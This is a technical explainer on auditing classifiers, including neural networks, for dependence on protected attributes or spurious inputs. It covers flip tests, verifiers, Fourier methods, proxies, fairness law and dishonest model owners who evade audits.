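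An auditor can also use a regular grid with ten evenly spaced values for each feature, from 0.05 to 0.95, so that every possible application is within 0.05 of a grid point. If R has no effect on the score at any grid point, its effect is at most 0.2 everywhere.

| Numerical features besides R | Random pairs for a 1 per cent error probability | Pairs on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,840 | 100 |
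| 5 | about 14.7 million | 100,000 |
| 10 | about 4.7 × 10^13 | 10 billion |

The grid gives certainty and needs fewer pairs, but neither method is practical with many numerical features. If there are other yes/no features, the auditor has to repeat the grid for each combination of their values.

With white-box access, the auditor can calculate an upper bound on the network's slope by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, taking the largest total in each layer, and multiplying these totals. The bound is valid because a ReLU never increases the difference between two values, but it can be far above the true slope. If each of ten layers has a largest total of 3, the bound is 59,049, which would raise the number of grid pairs in the first row from ten to about 295,000.

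Even when the slope is bounded, the region where R changes the decision can be arbitrarily narrow. For example, the score g + 0.000001·R − 0.5 has a slope of 1, but if the threshold is 0, R changes the decision only for GPAs within a millionth of 0.5. An auditor who sees the score can still conclude from the grid that R does not change the decision for anyone whose score is more than 0.2 from the threshold.

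### Rounding inputs to a grid

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, point out that computers store every number as a finite string of bits, so the bits of any network's inputs can be treated as yes/no features. The earlier theory therefore applies in principle, but the degree may be high. For example, if the software stores GPA as an eight-bit whole number from 0 to 255 and the pass mark is 151, the rule "GPA is at least 151" has degree 8 and depends on all eight bits.

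Rounding each number and treating it as a single feature with several values is usually better. A GPA from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.1 has 41 possible values. If the classifier has degree 3 and no feature has more than 41 values, a relevant yes/no feature changes the decision in at least one in 41² (1,681) pairs. Testing about 7,700 random pairs then gives a 1 per cent error probability. With steps of 0.01, the number of pairs needed rises to about 740,000.

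This works only if the software that makes the real decisions also rounds its inputs. If only the auditor rounds, the test covers only the grid points and cannot detect a spike between them. Building rounding into the software removes such spikes but may change decisions for applicants near a cut-off. The auditor also needs a degree bound for the network with rounded inputs, which rounding does not provide.

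### Testing for a few directions

A network may use many features but combine them into only a few weighted sums. *Is your function low-dimensional?* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2018) defines a linear k-junta as a yes/no function of numerical inputs that depends on at most k such sums, or directions. For example, a classifier that averages 1,000 numerical features and compares the result with a threshold is a linear 1-junta, although all 1,000 features are relevant.

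No tester can recognise linear k-juntas in general, even with two features and k = 1. A function could divide the plane into extremely thin parallel strips and assign each strip a random decision. It would depend on only one direction, but its answers to any fixed number of queries would look like coin flips. De and colleagues therefore also limit the function's surface area, which is the size of the boundary between yes and no, weighted by how common the inputs there are. They assume that inputs follow independent normal distributions.

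Their tester works as follows:

1. Pick several random points.
2. Around each point, consider a blurred version of the classifier, which averages its decisions over nearby inputs.
3. Find the direction in which each blurred version changes most on average. For a linear k-junta, all these directions lie in the same k-dimensional space.
4. Accept if the directions found fit into k dimensions, up to a small error.

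The tester estimates only the inner products between directions, which are enough to determine how many dimensions they span. It avoids writing out a direction in full because that would take more queries as the number of features grows. Its query count is polynomial in k, the surface area and 1/ε, and does not depend on the number of features.

A pass means a few weighted sums explain nearly all decisions, but R could have a weight in all of them. The test can also miss a narrow region where the classifier relies on R. A strip one millionth wide through the centre of the distribution adds only about 0.8 to the surface area and changes fewer than one decision in two million.

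### Noise stability in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly each token influences the output of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa on sequences of 256 tokens. A few tokens, especially the first and last ones, had much more influence than the rest, but every token had some, so it would be false to claim that these models completely ignore a token.

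They report that only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and contrast this with a limit of 1,024 from Friedgut's junta theorem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since at most ten tokens can each have a tenth or more of the total.

Haris and colleagues argue that noise stability describes such models better than average sensitivity, which changes one token at a time. To measure noise stability, they draw a random input X from a normal distribution and create a noisy copy

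Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z is an independent random input and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the copy is to the original. The noise stability is the average product of the outputs for X and Y. It equals the sum, over all degrees k, of ρ^k times the weight of the function's terms of degree k, where weight means the sum of squared coefficients.

High-degree terms lose most of their contribution because ρ^k is small for large k. If the total weight is 1 and the stability is at least 1 − δ, the weight at degree T or higher is therefore at most δ/(1 − ρ^T). With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and T = 15, this limit is about 1.3 per cent. (The paper's version of this result appears to be missing a minus sign.)

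Haris and colleagues compared the upper limits that the two measures give for the weight at degree 15 or higher. For the four models they tested, the limits from noise stability were between two and almost ten times lower. For RoBERTa, the limit fell from 0.19 to 0.02.

Researchers have also trained transformers with a term that rewards noise stability, meaning that the model's output stays similar when some tokens are replaced at random. On addition modulo 113, validation performance improved suddenly after about 3,300 training steps, compared with 4,500 without the term. On predicting the next token in Wikipedia text, the model reached high accuracy in about 75 per cent fewer steps.

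These experiments show that training is faster, but they don't show that a model ignores a particular token. Noise stability is an average over inputs, so it can be high even if R decides a few cases. The larger admissions classifier with 29 conditions has almost the same stability as the rule "admit everyone who passed the exam", but it depends on R.

### Comparing two copies of the network

A neural network verifier can prove statements about every input in a given range, including inputs in narrow regions. As in the search with a satisfiability solver, the auditor takes two copies of the network, one with R = 0 and one with R = 1, that share every other input, and requires them to make different decisions. The verifier then deals with the numerical part as follows:

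1. Write the weighted sums in both copies as linear equations.
2. For each ReLU, allow two cases. If its input is at most 0, it is off and outputs 0. Otherwise it is on and outputs its input.
3. Look for input values that satisfy all these conditions. Any solution is a witness pair. If no combination of cases has a solution, R is not relevant anywhere in the range.

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which a computer can solve quickly.

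Suppose GPA, g, runs from 0 to 1, the score is g + ReLU(g + R − 1.5), and the decision is yes if the score is at least 0.5. In the copy with R = 0, the ReLU outputs 0 because g − 1.5 is never positive, so the score is g. In the copy with R = 1, the ReLU's input is g − 0.5. The score in this copy is never lower than in the other, so the decisions can differ only if g is below 0.5 and the R = 1 score is at least 0.5.

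If the ReLU in the R = 1 copy is off, that copy's score is also g, which is below 0.5. If it is on, g is above 0.5, which contradicts the first condition. These two cases prove that R does not change the decision for any of the infinitely many GPAs, although it changes the score whenever g is above 0.5. If the pass mark were 0.7, the second case would have a solution at g = 0.65, where the score is 0.65 with R = 0 and 0.8 with R = 1. These two inputs would be a witness pair.

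The number of cases limits how large a network this method can handle. Two copies of a network with 100 ReLUs contain 200 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^200 combinations of on and off states. Verifiers reduce this number by calculating the range of values that each ReLU can receive, which may show that it is always on or always off. Showing this is harder when the inputs can vary over their whole range than when they stay close to one applicant. ReLU networks can also represent the logical formulas discussed earlier, so the hard cases for those formulas are hard here too.

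*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that in 2017, verifiers could not handle global robustness, a similar requirement that compares pairs of inputs across the whole input space. By 2023, researchers had shown that verifying some properties of this kind was feasible. This may be because trained networks use only a small part of the combinations available to them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual competition that compares current verifiers on standard hardware.

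An auditor should check exactly what a verifier has proved. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes a two-copy method for verifying robustness and fairness that takes the network's confidence into account. If a proof covers only confident decisions, R could still determine the outcome of borderline applications.

Explaining individual decisions is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding a smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network's decision remains intractable in general when the inputs are numerical. Even checking whether a given set of features fixes the decision requires a verifier.

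### Networks built from formulas

An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by building a network that is easy to audit. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a method that learns a logical formula from examples with yes/no features, then converts it into a ReLU network.

Each stage of the method uses pairs of examples that differ in one feature to estimate which features most influence the current formula's errors. It then looks for a short formula in those features that predicts the errors. Combining the two formulas with exclusive "or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, reverses the decisions predicted to be wrong.

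Small groups of ReLUs then reproduce each logical operation. For example, the network calculates "E and G" as

ReLU(E + G − 1) − ReLU(E + G − 2),

which is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the finished network agrees with the formula on every yes/no input. If R does not appear in the formula, it is therefore not relevant to the network. If R does appear, the auditor still needs to check it with a solver, because its effects may cancel.

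This guarantee does not cover fractional inputs. The formula "R XOR R" is false for both R = 0 and R = 1, but the network built from it outputs 1 when R = 0.5. Further training can also break the match between the network and the formula.

A separate guarantee limits the share of the truth table on which the network disagrees with the rule it was meant to learn. It requires these conditions:

- The influence estimates are accurate at every stage.
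- There is a clear gap between the influence of the selected features and that of the others.
- The errors at each stage depend on at most S features.
- Each stage uses new examples.

For m stages, B features and T examples, the disagreement is then at most a constant times

√(m(2^S + S·log(eB/S) + log(m/δ))/T),

where e is about 2.718 and δ is an error probability, to which the auditor must add the probability that the influence estimates are wrong. With three stages, S = 5, 100 features and δ = 0.01, reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 69,000 examples, if the constant is 1. The main result assumes uniformly random inputs, though Ghoukasian and Kratsios also extend it to other distributions.

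The tests used random rules and did not split the data between stages. With 15 features, eight of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the method reached 99.3 per cent accuracy when each stage could use eight features. A conventionally trained ReLU network reached 72.7 per cent. With 23 features and 4,000 examples, the method reached only 60.7 per cent, probably because the data contained on average about one pair per feature for estimating influence. When the training data included every possible input for 20 features, the method reached 91.8 per cent and conventional training reached 100 per cent. The formula therefore describes what the network does much more reliably than it describes the correct rule.

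### Why a tendency towards low degree is not a certificate

Several studies suggest that ordinary training also favours simple functions. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that many types of network tend to learn low-degree solutions when their inputs are yes/no features. Haris and colleagues cite evidence that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Transformers also have difficulty learning parity over many features, although they can represent it.

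This evidence does not establish the degree bound that the flip tests need, because a network can be very close to a low-degree function and still use R in a few cases. Zhang and colleagues prove results about networks assumed to minimise a degree-based measure, but they do not show that a particular trained network minimises it.

Low degree also does not determine which features a network uses. If GPA and hometown always agree in the training data, as in the earlier example, a rule based on either one alone fits the data equally well. Both rules have degree 1, so a preference for low degree gives no reason to expect the network to use GPA rather than hometown.

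The tendency can still help an auditor decide where to look first. For a network with yes/no inputs, the pairs from the exact flip test are a sensible place to start, because they change only a few features of a typical application. Any witness pair among them proves dependence, whatever the network's degree.

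## Auditing reliance on protected attributes

An auditor can test a classifier for discrimination by checking whether changing someone's sex or race on an application would change the decision, or whether the classifier approves one group more often than another. A classifier can pass either test and fail the other.

### Dependence and disparity

Suppose a lender's software approves applicants if they live in a certain postcode and rejects all others. The postcode is home to 80 per cent of one racial group's applicants and 30 per cent of another's. The software never reads race, so race has zero influence, but the two groups' approval rates differ by 50 percentage points.

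A second lender approves men whose application number is even and women whose number is odd. Changing an applicant's sex always reverses the decision, so sex has an influence of 1. If half the men and half the women have even numbers, the lender approves half of each group, and there is no gap in approval rates.

Researchers call equal approval rates "statistical parity". They sometimes use "individual fairness" to mean the other requirement, that no two applicants who differ only in protected attributes get different decisions. This requirement holds exactly when no protected attribute is relevant.

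The classifier's polynomial shows how the influence of sex is related to the gap in approval rates between men and women. With features and decisions coded as −1 and 1, the influence of sex is, as before, the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain sex. If the features are also independent and uniform, the gap is the absolute value of the coefficient of the term with sex alone. This is because every term with another feature averages to zero over men and over women, so the polynomial's averages for the two groups differ by twice that value. The approval rates differ by half as much as the averages, because no (−1) and yes (1) are two units apart.

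The second lender's polynomial is, up to sign, the product of sex and application number. Its only nonzero coefficient is on a two-feature term, so sex has an influence of 1 but causes no gap. When features are independent, zero influence guarantees a zero gap. The first lender's rule has a gap only because postcode and race are correlated.

### Finding the largest coefficients

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses these Fourier coefficients to audit a model by querying it. The tool finds the large coefficients without calculating all 2^n, using a method Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989.

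The method sorts terms into buckets. A bucket's weight is the sum of its terms' squared coefficients, and the weights of all buckets add up to 1. Suppose the auditor wants to find every coefficient of size 0.3 or more. A bucket with weight below 0.09 cannot contain one, so the auditor discards it, then splits each remaining bucket according to whether its terms contain the next feature. The auditor repeats both steps until every bucket holds a single term. At most 11 buckets can remain after each round of discarding, because 12 would have a total weight above 1.

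In the admissions classifier, the terms that contain E (passed the exam) have a combined weight of 0.9375 and the others have a combined weight of 0.0625, so the auditor immediately discards the bucket of terms without E. Four more splits leave a single term, E alone, whose coefficient is 15/16.

The auditor estimates the weights from pairs of queries. For the terms without E, each pair consists of two applicants who share the values of F, G, W and R but have separately drawn exam results. The auditor multiplies the two decisions in each pair and averages the products over many pairs to estimate the weight.

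This search finds no term with R (rich hometown), although R is relevant. Each of the 16 terms that contain R has a coefficient of 1/16 or −1/16, and their squares sum to R's influence, 1/16. An auditor who added up only the large coefficients would report that R has no influence. Auditors can therefore use this method to estimate strong effects, but not to certify that a classifier ignores an attribute.

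Ajarra and colleagues use the coefficients to estimate the gap in approval rates and two measures of how stable decisions are when several features change at random. They call one of the stability measures individual fairness, but it does not single out the protected attribute.

In tests with three types of model on data about reoffending, student performance and drug use, the tool's average error in estimating the gap was between 0.006 and 0.220, compared with 0.077 to 0.254 for uniform random sampling. The tool was more accurate than uniform sampling in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in four of them its error was above 0.1. That is large for an audit, since a simple random sample of 500 people from each group estimates the gap with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

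### Searching a neural network for witness pairs

Biswas and Rajan (2022) look for exact answers in neural networks by comparing two copies of each network to find witness pairs, as in the previous section. A standard solver alone settled only one of their 25 networks in 30 hours, so their tool, Fairify, simplifies the problem before running the solver.

Fairify first divides the range of each feature into pieces. Every combination of pieces forms a box of possible inputs, which Fairify checks separately. Within a box, many neurons are never active. To find them, Fairify calculates the highest total each neuron can receive by taking the highest possible value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest possible value of every input with a negative weight. If this total is not above zero, the neuron always outputs 0 and Fairify removes it. The solver then checks the remaining neurons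 one at a time and removes any others it can prove are always inactive.

The small network from the previous section shows why this helps. Its score is g + ReLU(g + R − 1.5), where g is a GPA between 0 and 1, and the pass mark is 0.5. If g is at most 0.5, the neuron receives at most 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0, so Fairify could remove it. The score is then g, which does not depend on R. If g is at least 0.5, the score is at least 0.5 whatever R is, so everyone passes. Splitting the range of GPAs at 0.5 is therefore enough to prove that R never changes a decision.

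If the solver cannot settle a box in 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive on 1,000 simulated inputs and appear unlikely to become active. Removing them can change the network's decisions, so a certificate obtained this way applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original. An auditor of the original network should confirm any witness pair by running it through that network.

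The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. They predicted whether bank customers would open a term deposit, whether borrowers were good credit risks, or whether people earned more than $50,000. Fairify found violations in 19 networks within 30 minutes each. With smaller boxes and a one-hour limit, it found violations in three more. It could not reach a verdict on the other three, and it certified none of the 25 as fair overall.

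The next table shows results for five networks after 30 minutes.

| Network | Protected attribute | Boxes in total | Boxes tried | Certified | With a violation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 35 neurons | Age | 510 | 510 | 354 | 156 | 0 |
| Credit, 24 neurons | Sex | 201 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 |
| Credit, 23 neurons | Sex | 201 | 201 | 6 | 195 | 0 |
| Income, 71 neurons | Race | 16,000 | 23 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
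| Income, 221 neurons | Race | 16,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A violation in any box proves that a network uses the attribute, but certifying the whole network requires every box to pass. The two small credit networks have nearly the same number of neurons, but one violates the requirement in two boxes and the other in 195. An owner could use such results to find where the network needs repair.

A violation may involve very unusual people. In one pair that Biswas and Rajan report, both people are 89 and work 59 hours a week. Auditors can limit the search to a group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. They can also test a stricter requirement by allowing another feature, such as marital status, to differ too. But a violation of the stricter requirement does not prove that the protected attribute is relevant, because the difference in marital status may have caused the different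 decision.

### Training a network to ignore an attribute

Any of these networks will pass the audit if the software replaces everyone's race with the same fixed value before running the network, because race then cannot change the decision. The network may become less accurate, because it was trained with real values. An owner can avoid this by training a network without race.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, instead keep the attribute as an input and try to train a network that never uses it. They start from a network with weights close to zero and use Fairify to prove that it is individually fair. This worked for six starting networks and took between 2.3 and 38.1 minutes. These networks were easy to certify because they had learned almost nothing. The income network was correct 75.4 per cent of the time, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

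Training then uses randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer sensitive questions at random so that no single answer reveals the truth. Each time the program trains on a record, it may replace the protected attribute's value with another. Zhang and Sun choose how often to replace it so that, on average, the updates should not make the network treat the values differently.

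Zhang and Sun's theorem holds only in expectation, although they present it as a guarantee that the trained network is fair. Suppose the program keeps the recorded sex half the time and changes it the other half. Sex is then noise, and the average update gives it no weight. But in a finite training run, the noise will probably correlate slightly with the outcomes by chance, and the network can pick up a small weight on sex. Even a tiny weight can make the decision depend on sex for applicants close to the threshold. A proof about the trained network would require running a verifier on it, and Zhang and Sun ran Fairify only on the starting networks.

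In tests on held-out records, changing the protected attribute changed none of the finished networks' predictions in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, the share of predictions that stayed the same ranged from 96.8 per cent for age in the income data to 25.6 per cent for gender in data on law students. If the roughly 4,480 test records in the law data were a random sample, finding no changes among them gives 95 per cent confidence that gender affects fewer than about 0.07 per cent of the finished network's predictions in that population. This is strong statistical evidence but not an exact certificate.

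The method reduced accuracy slightly, by an average of about 0.7 percentage points across the nine cases compared with ordinary training, although the drop was 4.8 points for predicting reoffending. Training on the income data took only about 2 per cent longer. Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary training and three other fairness methods, but not with a network trained without the protected attribute, so we cannot tell from their results whether the method is any better than leaving the attribute out.

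### Proxies

A classifier that does not take race as an input can still use proxies for it, such as a postcode, first name or school. There are several ways to audit a classifier's reliance on such proxies.

The auditor can list the suspected proxies and redraw all their values at once. If the decision never or rarely changes, the classifier makes little use of anything on the list. Frequent changes are harder to interpret, because a proxy can also have a legitimate purpose. In the earlier moving company example, the ability to lift heavy weights was strongly correlated with gender but also relevant to the job.

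An auditor can also remove what a feature reveals about the protected attribute and then measure the gap again. In the postcode example, suppose the two racial groups are the same size, so 55 per cent of all applicants live in the favoured postcode. The auditor can change records at random until 55 per cent of each group is listed there. This means moving out about 31 per cent of the first group's applicants who live in the favoured postcode, and moving in about 36 per cent of the second group's applicants who live elsewhere. The software then approves 55 per cent of each group, so the whole gap came from postcode.

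This works well as a test, but using it to correct real decisions would remove the large gap by making the decisions depend on race, which they did not under the original rule. Someone who lives in the favoured postcode would now have a 31 per cent chance of rejection if they belonged to the first group and no chance of rejection if they belonged to the second.

Removing information about group membership from one feature at a time may also fail. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, and Y equals X for members of one group and the opposite of X for members of the other. Each person's group can be determined from X and Y together, but not from either feature alone. The auditor therefore has to adjust suspected proxies jointly.

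*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) audits one decision at a time. The method sets the protected attributes and their proxies to the values of a favoured group, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if it changes. But in the main experiment the "proxies" are sex, race and an indicator for being over 40, so the experiment tests direct use of protected attributes and not the use of features such as postcode.

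Barach trained a simple scoring model on census income data and treated a high predicted income as a decision to advance a candidate. Of the 14,653 test decisions, 8.0 per cent changed when the protected attributes did. Only 0.9 per cent went from rejection to approval, so the other 7.1 per cent must have gone from approval to rejection. Age is the likely reason, because the method treats everyone as under 40 and older people tend to earn more.

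Barach then calculated what would happen if the employer reversed every flagged decision. Women would advance at 44.9 per cent of the rate for men, up from 7.8 per cent, and the corresponding figure for race would rise from 38.6 to 58.2 per cent. The reversals would also cut the overall share of candidates who advance from 12.8 to about 6.6 per cent, so much of the apparent improvement may come from rejecting people who had previously advanced. Barach attributes the remaining difference to education, working hours and other features that count as merit but correlate with the protected attributes.

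The study also reports that the size of the score change identifies flagged decisions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.963, meaning that a random flagged decision has a 96.3 per cent chance of ranking above a random unflagged one. But the same two scores determine which decisions are flagged, so an auditor who has them already knows which ones they are. According to the study, reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest score changes finds 55 per cent of the wrongly rejected candidates. Reviewing only the rejections that became approvals, which make up 0.9 per cent of decisions, would find all of them.

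Some explanations measure how much of a score comes from protected attributes. Ranking decisions by this share did worse than chance at identifying those that changed, with an area under the curve of 0.265. A candidate far below the threshold can have a large share and still have no chance of a different decision, while a small effect can change the outcome for a candidate close to the threshold.

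The auditor should also test the attributes separately, because their effects can cancel out when all of them change together.

### Does it make sense to change only race?

An important objection to these tests is that race can affect where people grow up, which schools they attend, what names they have and how others treat them. A record in which only race has changed may therefore not describe anyone who could exist. On this view, a test that holds everything else fixed removes most of what race means in people's lives, so it cannot measure racial discrimination.

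The auditor can reply, as with other unrealistic inputs, that the test concerns the software, which receives race as a separate entry. Barach defends the method this way, arguing that it tests how the deployed model uses its inputs and requires no theory of how race affects people's lives.

This reply justifies treating a witness pair as proof that the software uses race. But the objection is correct that software without a witness pair can still treat racial groups unfairly, as the postcode example shows.

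Some researchers try to answer the broader question with a causal model, which describes how the protected attribute affects other features. They change the attribute and update the other features accordingly. For example, the version of the admissions classifier that ignores hometown admits a first-time applicant from a rich hometown who passed the exam and has a high GPA but no work experience. It would still admit the applicant if only the hometown changed. But if the high GPA came from better schools in the rich hometown, the causal model would lower the GPA too, and the classifier would reject the applicant. The answer depends on the assumed link between hometown and GPA, which the auditor cannot verify by querying the classifier.

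To avoid inventing people, Ajarra and colleagues draw a random member of each group and measure the probability that the two get different decisions. For the postcode rule, this is 0.8·0.7 + 0.2·0.3 = 0.62. But a lender that decided every application by tossing a coin would score 0.5, although it used no feature and had no gap in approval rates. So this measure alone cannot show whether a classifier relies on race. Ajarra and colleagues use it as a step towards calculating the gap.

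The objection also affects which records an auditor should test. The income data used in many of these studies has separate entries for sex and for family relationship, which includes "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex entry can therefore produce a record of a female husband. An auditor who wants evidence of actual harm should exclude such records, or change both entries together and report the result as the effect of both.

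### What the law requires

Proving that a classifier does not use a protected attribute may not satisfy a law that also prohibits unequal effects. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently because of their race or sex (disparate treatment). It also covers disparate impact, where a practice affects groups unequally and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job.

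Proof that a classifier ignores sex is good evidence against a claim that the software itself treated a woman differently because of the sex entered on her form. It does not rule out that someone chose a proxy in order to exclude women, or that a manager overrode the software. It also does not rebut a claim of disparate impact.

According to Barach, the main US test for unequal impact is the four-fifths rule. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and a ratio below 80 per cent fails the test.

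| Rule | Influence of the protected attribute | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Passes the four-fifths rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one postcode | 0 | 80% and 30% | 0.375 | No |
| Approve men with even numbers and women with odd numbers | 1 | 50% and 50% | 1 | Yes |

The first rule would pass an audit for non-use but fail the four-fifths rule, and the second would do the opposite. An audit that includes only one of these tests can therefore miss clear discrimination that the other would detect.

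New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools used in employment decisions. Barach notes that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. Proof of non-use contains neither, so it could not replace this audit. Calculating impact ratios also requires data on the sex and race of actual candidates, while proving non-use requires access to the software but no real candidates.

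The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, which makes it subject to transparency and human oversight requirements. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) also cites Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Proof that a classifier ignores race does not explain why it rejected a particular person. A sufficient reason, which lists facts that guaranteed the decision, would come closer to doing so.

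Barach argues that recent laws and court cases all call for evidence about individual decisions. Such evidence would help a rejected applicant challenge the result. One of the cases is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants who allege age discrimination by screening software. But Local Law 144, the most specific audit requirement that Barach discusses, requires group figures. An employer that wants to prepare for both kinds of claim needs to measure the effect on groups and test for reliance on protected attributes.

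### When the audited model is not the one in use

Even a correct audit may not apply to the model now making decisions about people, because the owner may have updated it since the audit. Thorough audits can take months, and companies often need to change their models sooner than that.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose that the model's owner tell the auditor in advance which kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then estimates the current gap in approval rates and identifies which of the possible new models would preserve it. The owner can switch to any of these without changing the result of the audit.

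This approach works for measuring gaps in approval rates, but not for proving that a classifier doesn't use a protected attribute. Suppose the lender replaces its postcode rule with one that randomly approves 80 per cent of the first racial group and 30 per cent of the second. The gap is still 0.5, but the lender now uses race directly. An auditor therefore has to renew a certificate of non-use after each update, unless they can prove that the update changed no decisions.

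A dishonest owner may also answer the auditor's queries differently from those of ordinary users. According to a Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

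An owner can sometimes pass an audit by changing only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that if an auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, the owner can change two answers to reduce the measured gap by 0.01. They propose hiding which answers the auditor will check. The owner first records decisions for a much larger set of people and commits to them. The auditor then retrieves a random selection through a cryptographic method that keeps the selection secret from the owner. The auditor also includes some people whose real decisions are already known, for example from using the public service, and checks whether the answers match.

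In a set of 2,000 people split equally between two groups, the owner would need to change at least ten answers to reduce the gap by 0.01. An owner who wanted to be fairly sure of passing would need to change more, because the auditor's random sample might have a larger gap than the full set. In experiments on three datasets, the chance of catching the owner often roughly doubled. It remained very small in a dataset where the smaller group made up only about 8 per cent of the records, because hiding a gap there takes few false answers. The calculation assumes the owner wants an 80 per cent chance of passing. An owner who accepted a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

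In their work on bias probes, Ajarra and Basu consider a model owner who falsifies some answers once the auditor's estimate begins to reveal a gap between groups. Their method compares members of different groups without reconstructing the model, and it can still estimate the gap if each comparison has less than a one-half chance of being false.

These methods address gaps between groups. Tests of whether a classifier ignores a protected attribute are easier to cheat, because the owner can recognise two queries that differ only in race and give both the same answer. An auditor can make such pairs harder to recognise by sending the two queries at different times, from different accounts and among many unrelated ones. The auditor can also compare the answers with decisions that real users received.

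White-box proofs have a similar weakness because they apply only to the copy of the model that the owner provides. Godinot and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an owner prove facts about a model without revealing it, including one that checks fairness on the data the model receives once deployed. These methods need the owner's cooperation and can require a lot of computing power.

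## Auditing reliance on spurious inputs

A spurious input is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The pen marks on X-ray films mentioned at the start would be an example if doctors tended to draw on the films of patients with cancer. Image backgrounds and stray phrases in prompts can also be spurious.

An auditor can flip an applicant's sex or hometown directly because each has its own entry on the application form. A pen mark in an image covers hundreds of pixels, and changing one of them reveals very little, so the auditor first has to turn the mark into a yes/no feature.

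### Turning parts of an input into features

An auditor can cut the input into parts, such as image patches, words or sentences, and treat each part as a feature that equals 1 if the part is kept and 0 if it is masked, for example by painting a patch grey or replacing a word with a placeholder. The image or text stays fixed, and the features only determine which parts of it the model receives. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) uses this construction to apply the theory of Boolean functions to image and language models.

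The other way is to insert a chosen cue into inputs that lack it, or remove it from inputs that have it. The feature then equals 1 if the cue is present.

### An example with three patches

Suppose an X-ray has three patches. L contains a shadow on the lung, M contains a pen mark, and C is an empty corner. The auditor queries the classifier on all eight combinations of masked and unmasked patches, where an output of 1 means "cancer".

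The auditor computes the polynomial's coefficients one set of patches at a time, from the smallest sets to the largest. Each set's coefficient is the output when only its patches are visible, minus the sum of the coefficients of all its proper subsets.

| Visible patches | Output | Coefficients to subtract | Coefficient of this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 |
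| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, M | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 |
| L, C | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| M, C | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| L, M, C | 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The polynomial is L + M − LM, which has degree 2. Patch C does not appear in it, so C is not relevant. Flipping M changes the output by 1 − L, so the pen mark affects the output exactly when the shadow is masked. Its influence is therefore 1/2.

Masking the pen mark on the complete X-ray does not change the classifier's output, because the shadow alone is enough for a "cancer" result. An auditor who ran only this test would miss the classifier's reliance on the mark.

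### Twelve patches

Suppose the auditor cuts the X-ray into three rows of four patches, numbered from the top left. The shadow covers patches 6 and 7, and the pen mark is in patch 12. There are 2^12 = 4,096 masked versions, few enough to query the classifier on all of them.

A computer can find the coefficients by going through the patches one at a time. For each pair of versions that differ only in the current patch, it replaces the number stored for the version with the patch visible by the difference between the two. After 12 rounds of 2,048 subtractions, the stored numbers are the coefficients. Suppose the result is

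x₆x₇ + x₁₂ − x₆x₇x₁₂.

The degree is 3, and three patches are relevant.

| Patch | Masking it changes the decision when | Witness pairs | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (pen mark) | 6 or 7 is masked | 1,536 of 2,048 | 3/4 |
| 6 (shadow) | 7 is visible and 12 is masked | 512 of 2,048 | 1/4 |
| 7 (shadow) | 6 is visible and 12 is masked | 512 of 2,048 | 1/4 |
| The other nine | Never | 0 | 0 |

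These figures are exact because the auditor has queried every input. The complete image has two sufficient reasons: patches 6 and 7 together, and patch 12 alone. The classifier would therefore report cancer if it were given only the pen mark.

The result applies only to masked versions of this one X-ray, with this grid and this way of masking. The nine unused patches could matter on another patient's X-ray, or on this one if the auditor blurred patches instead of painting them grey.

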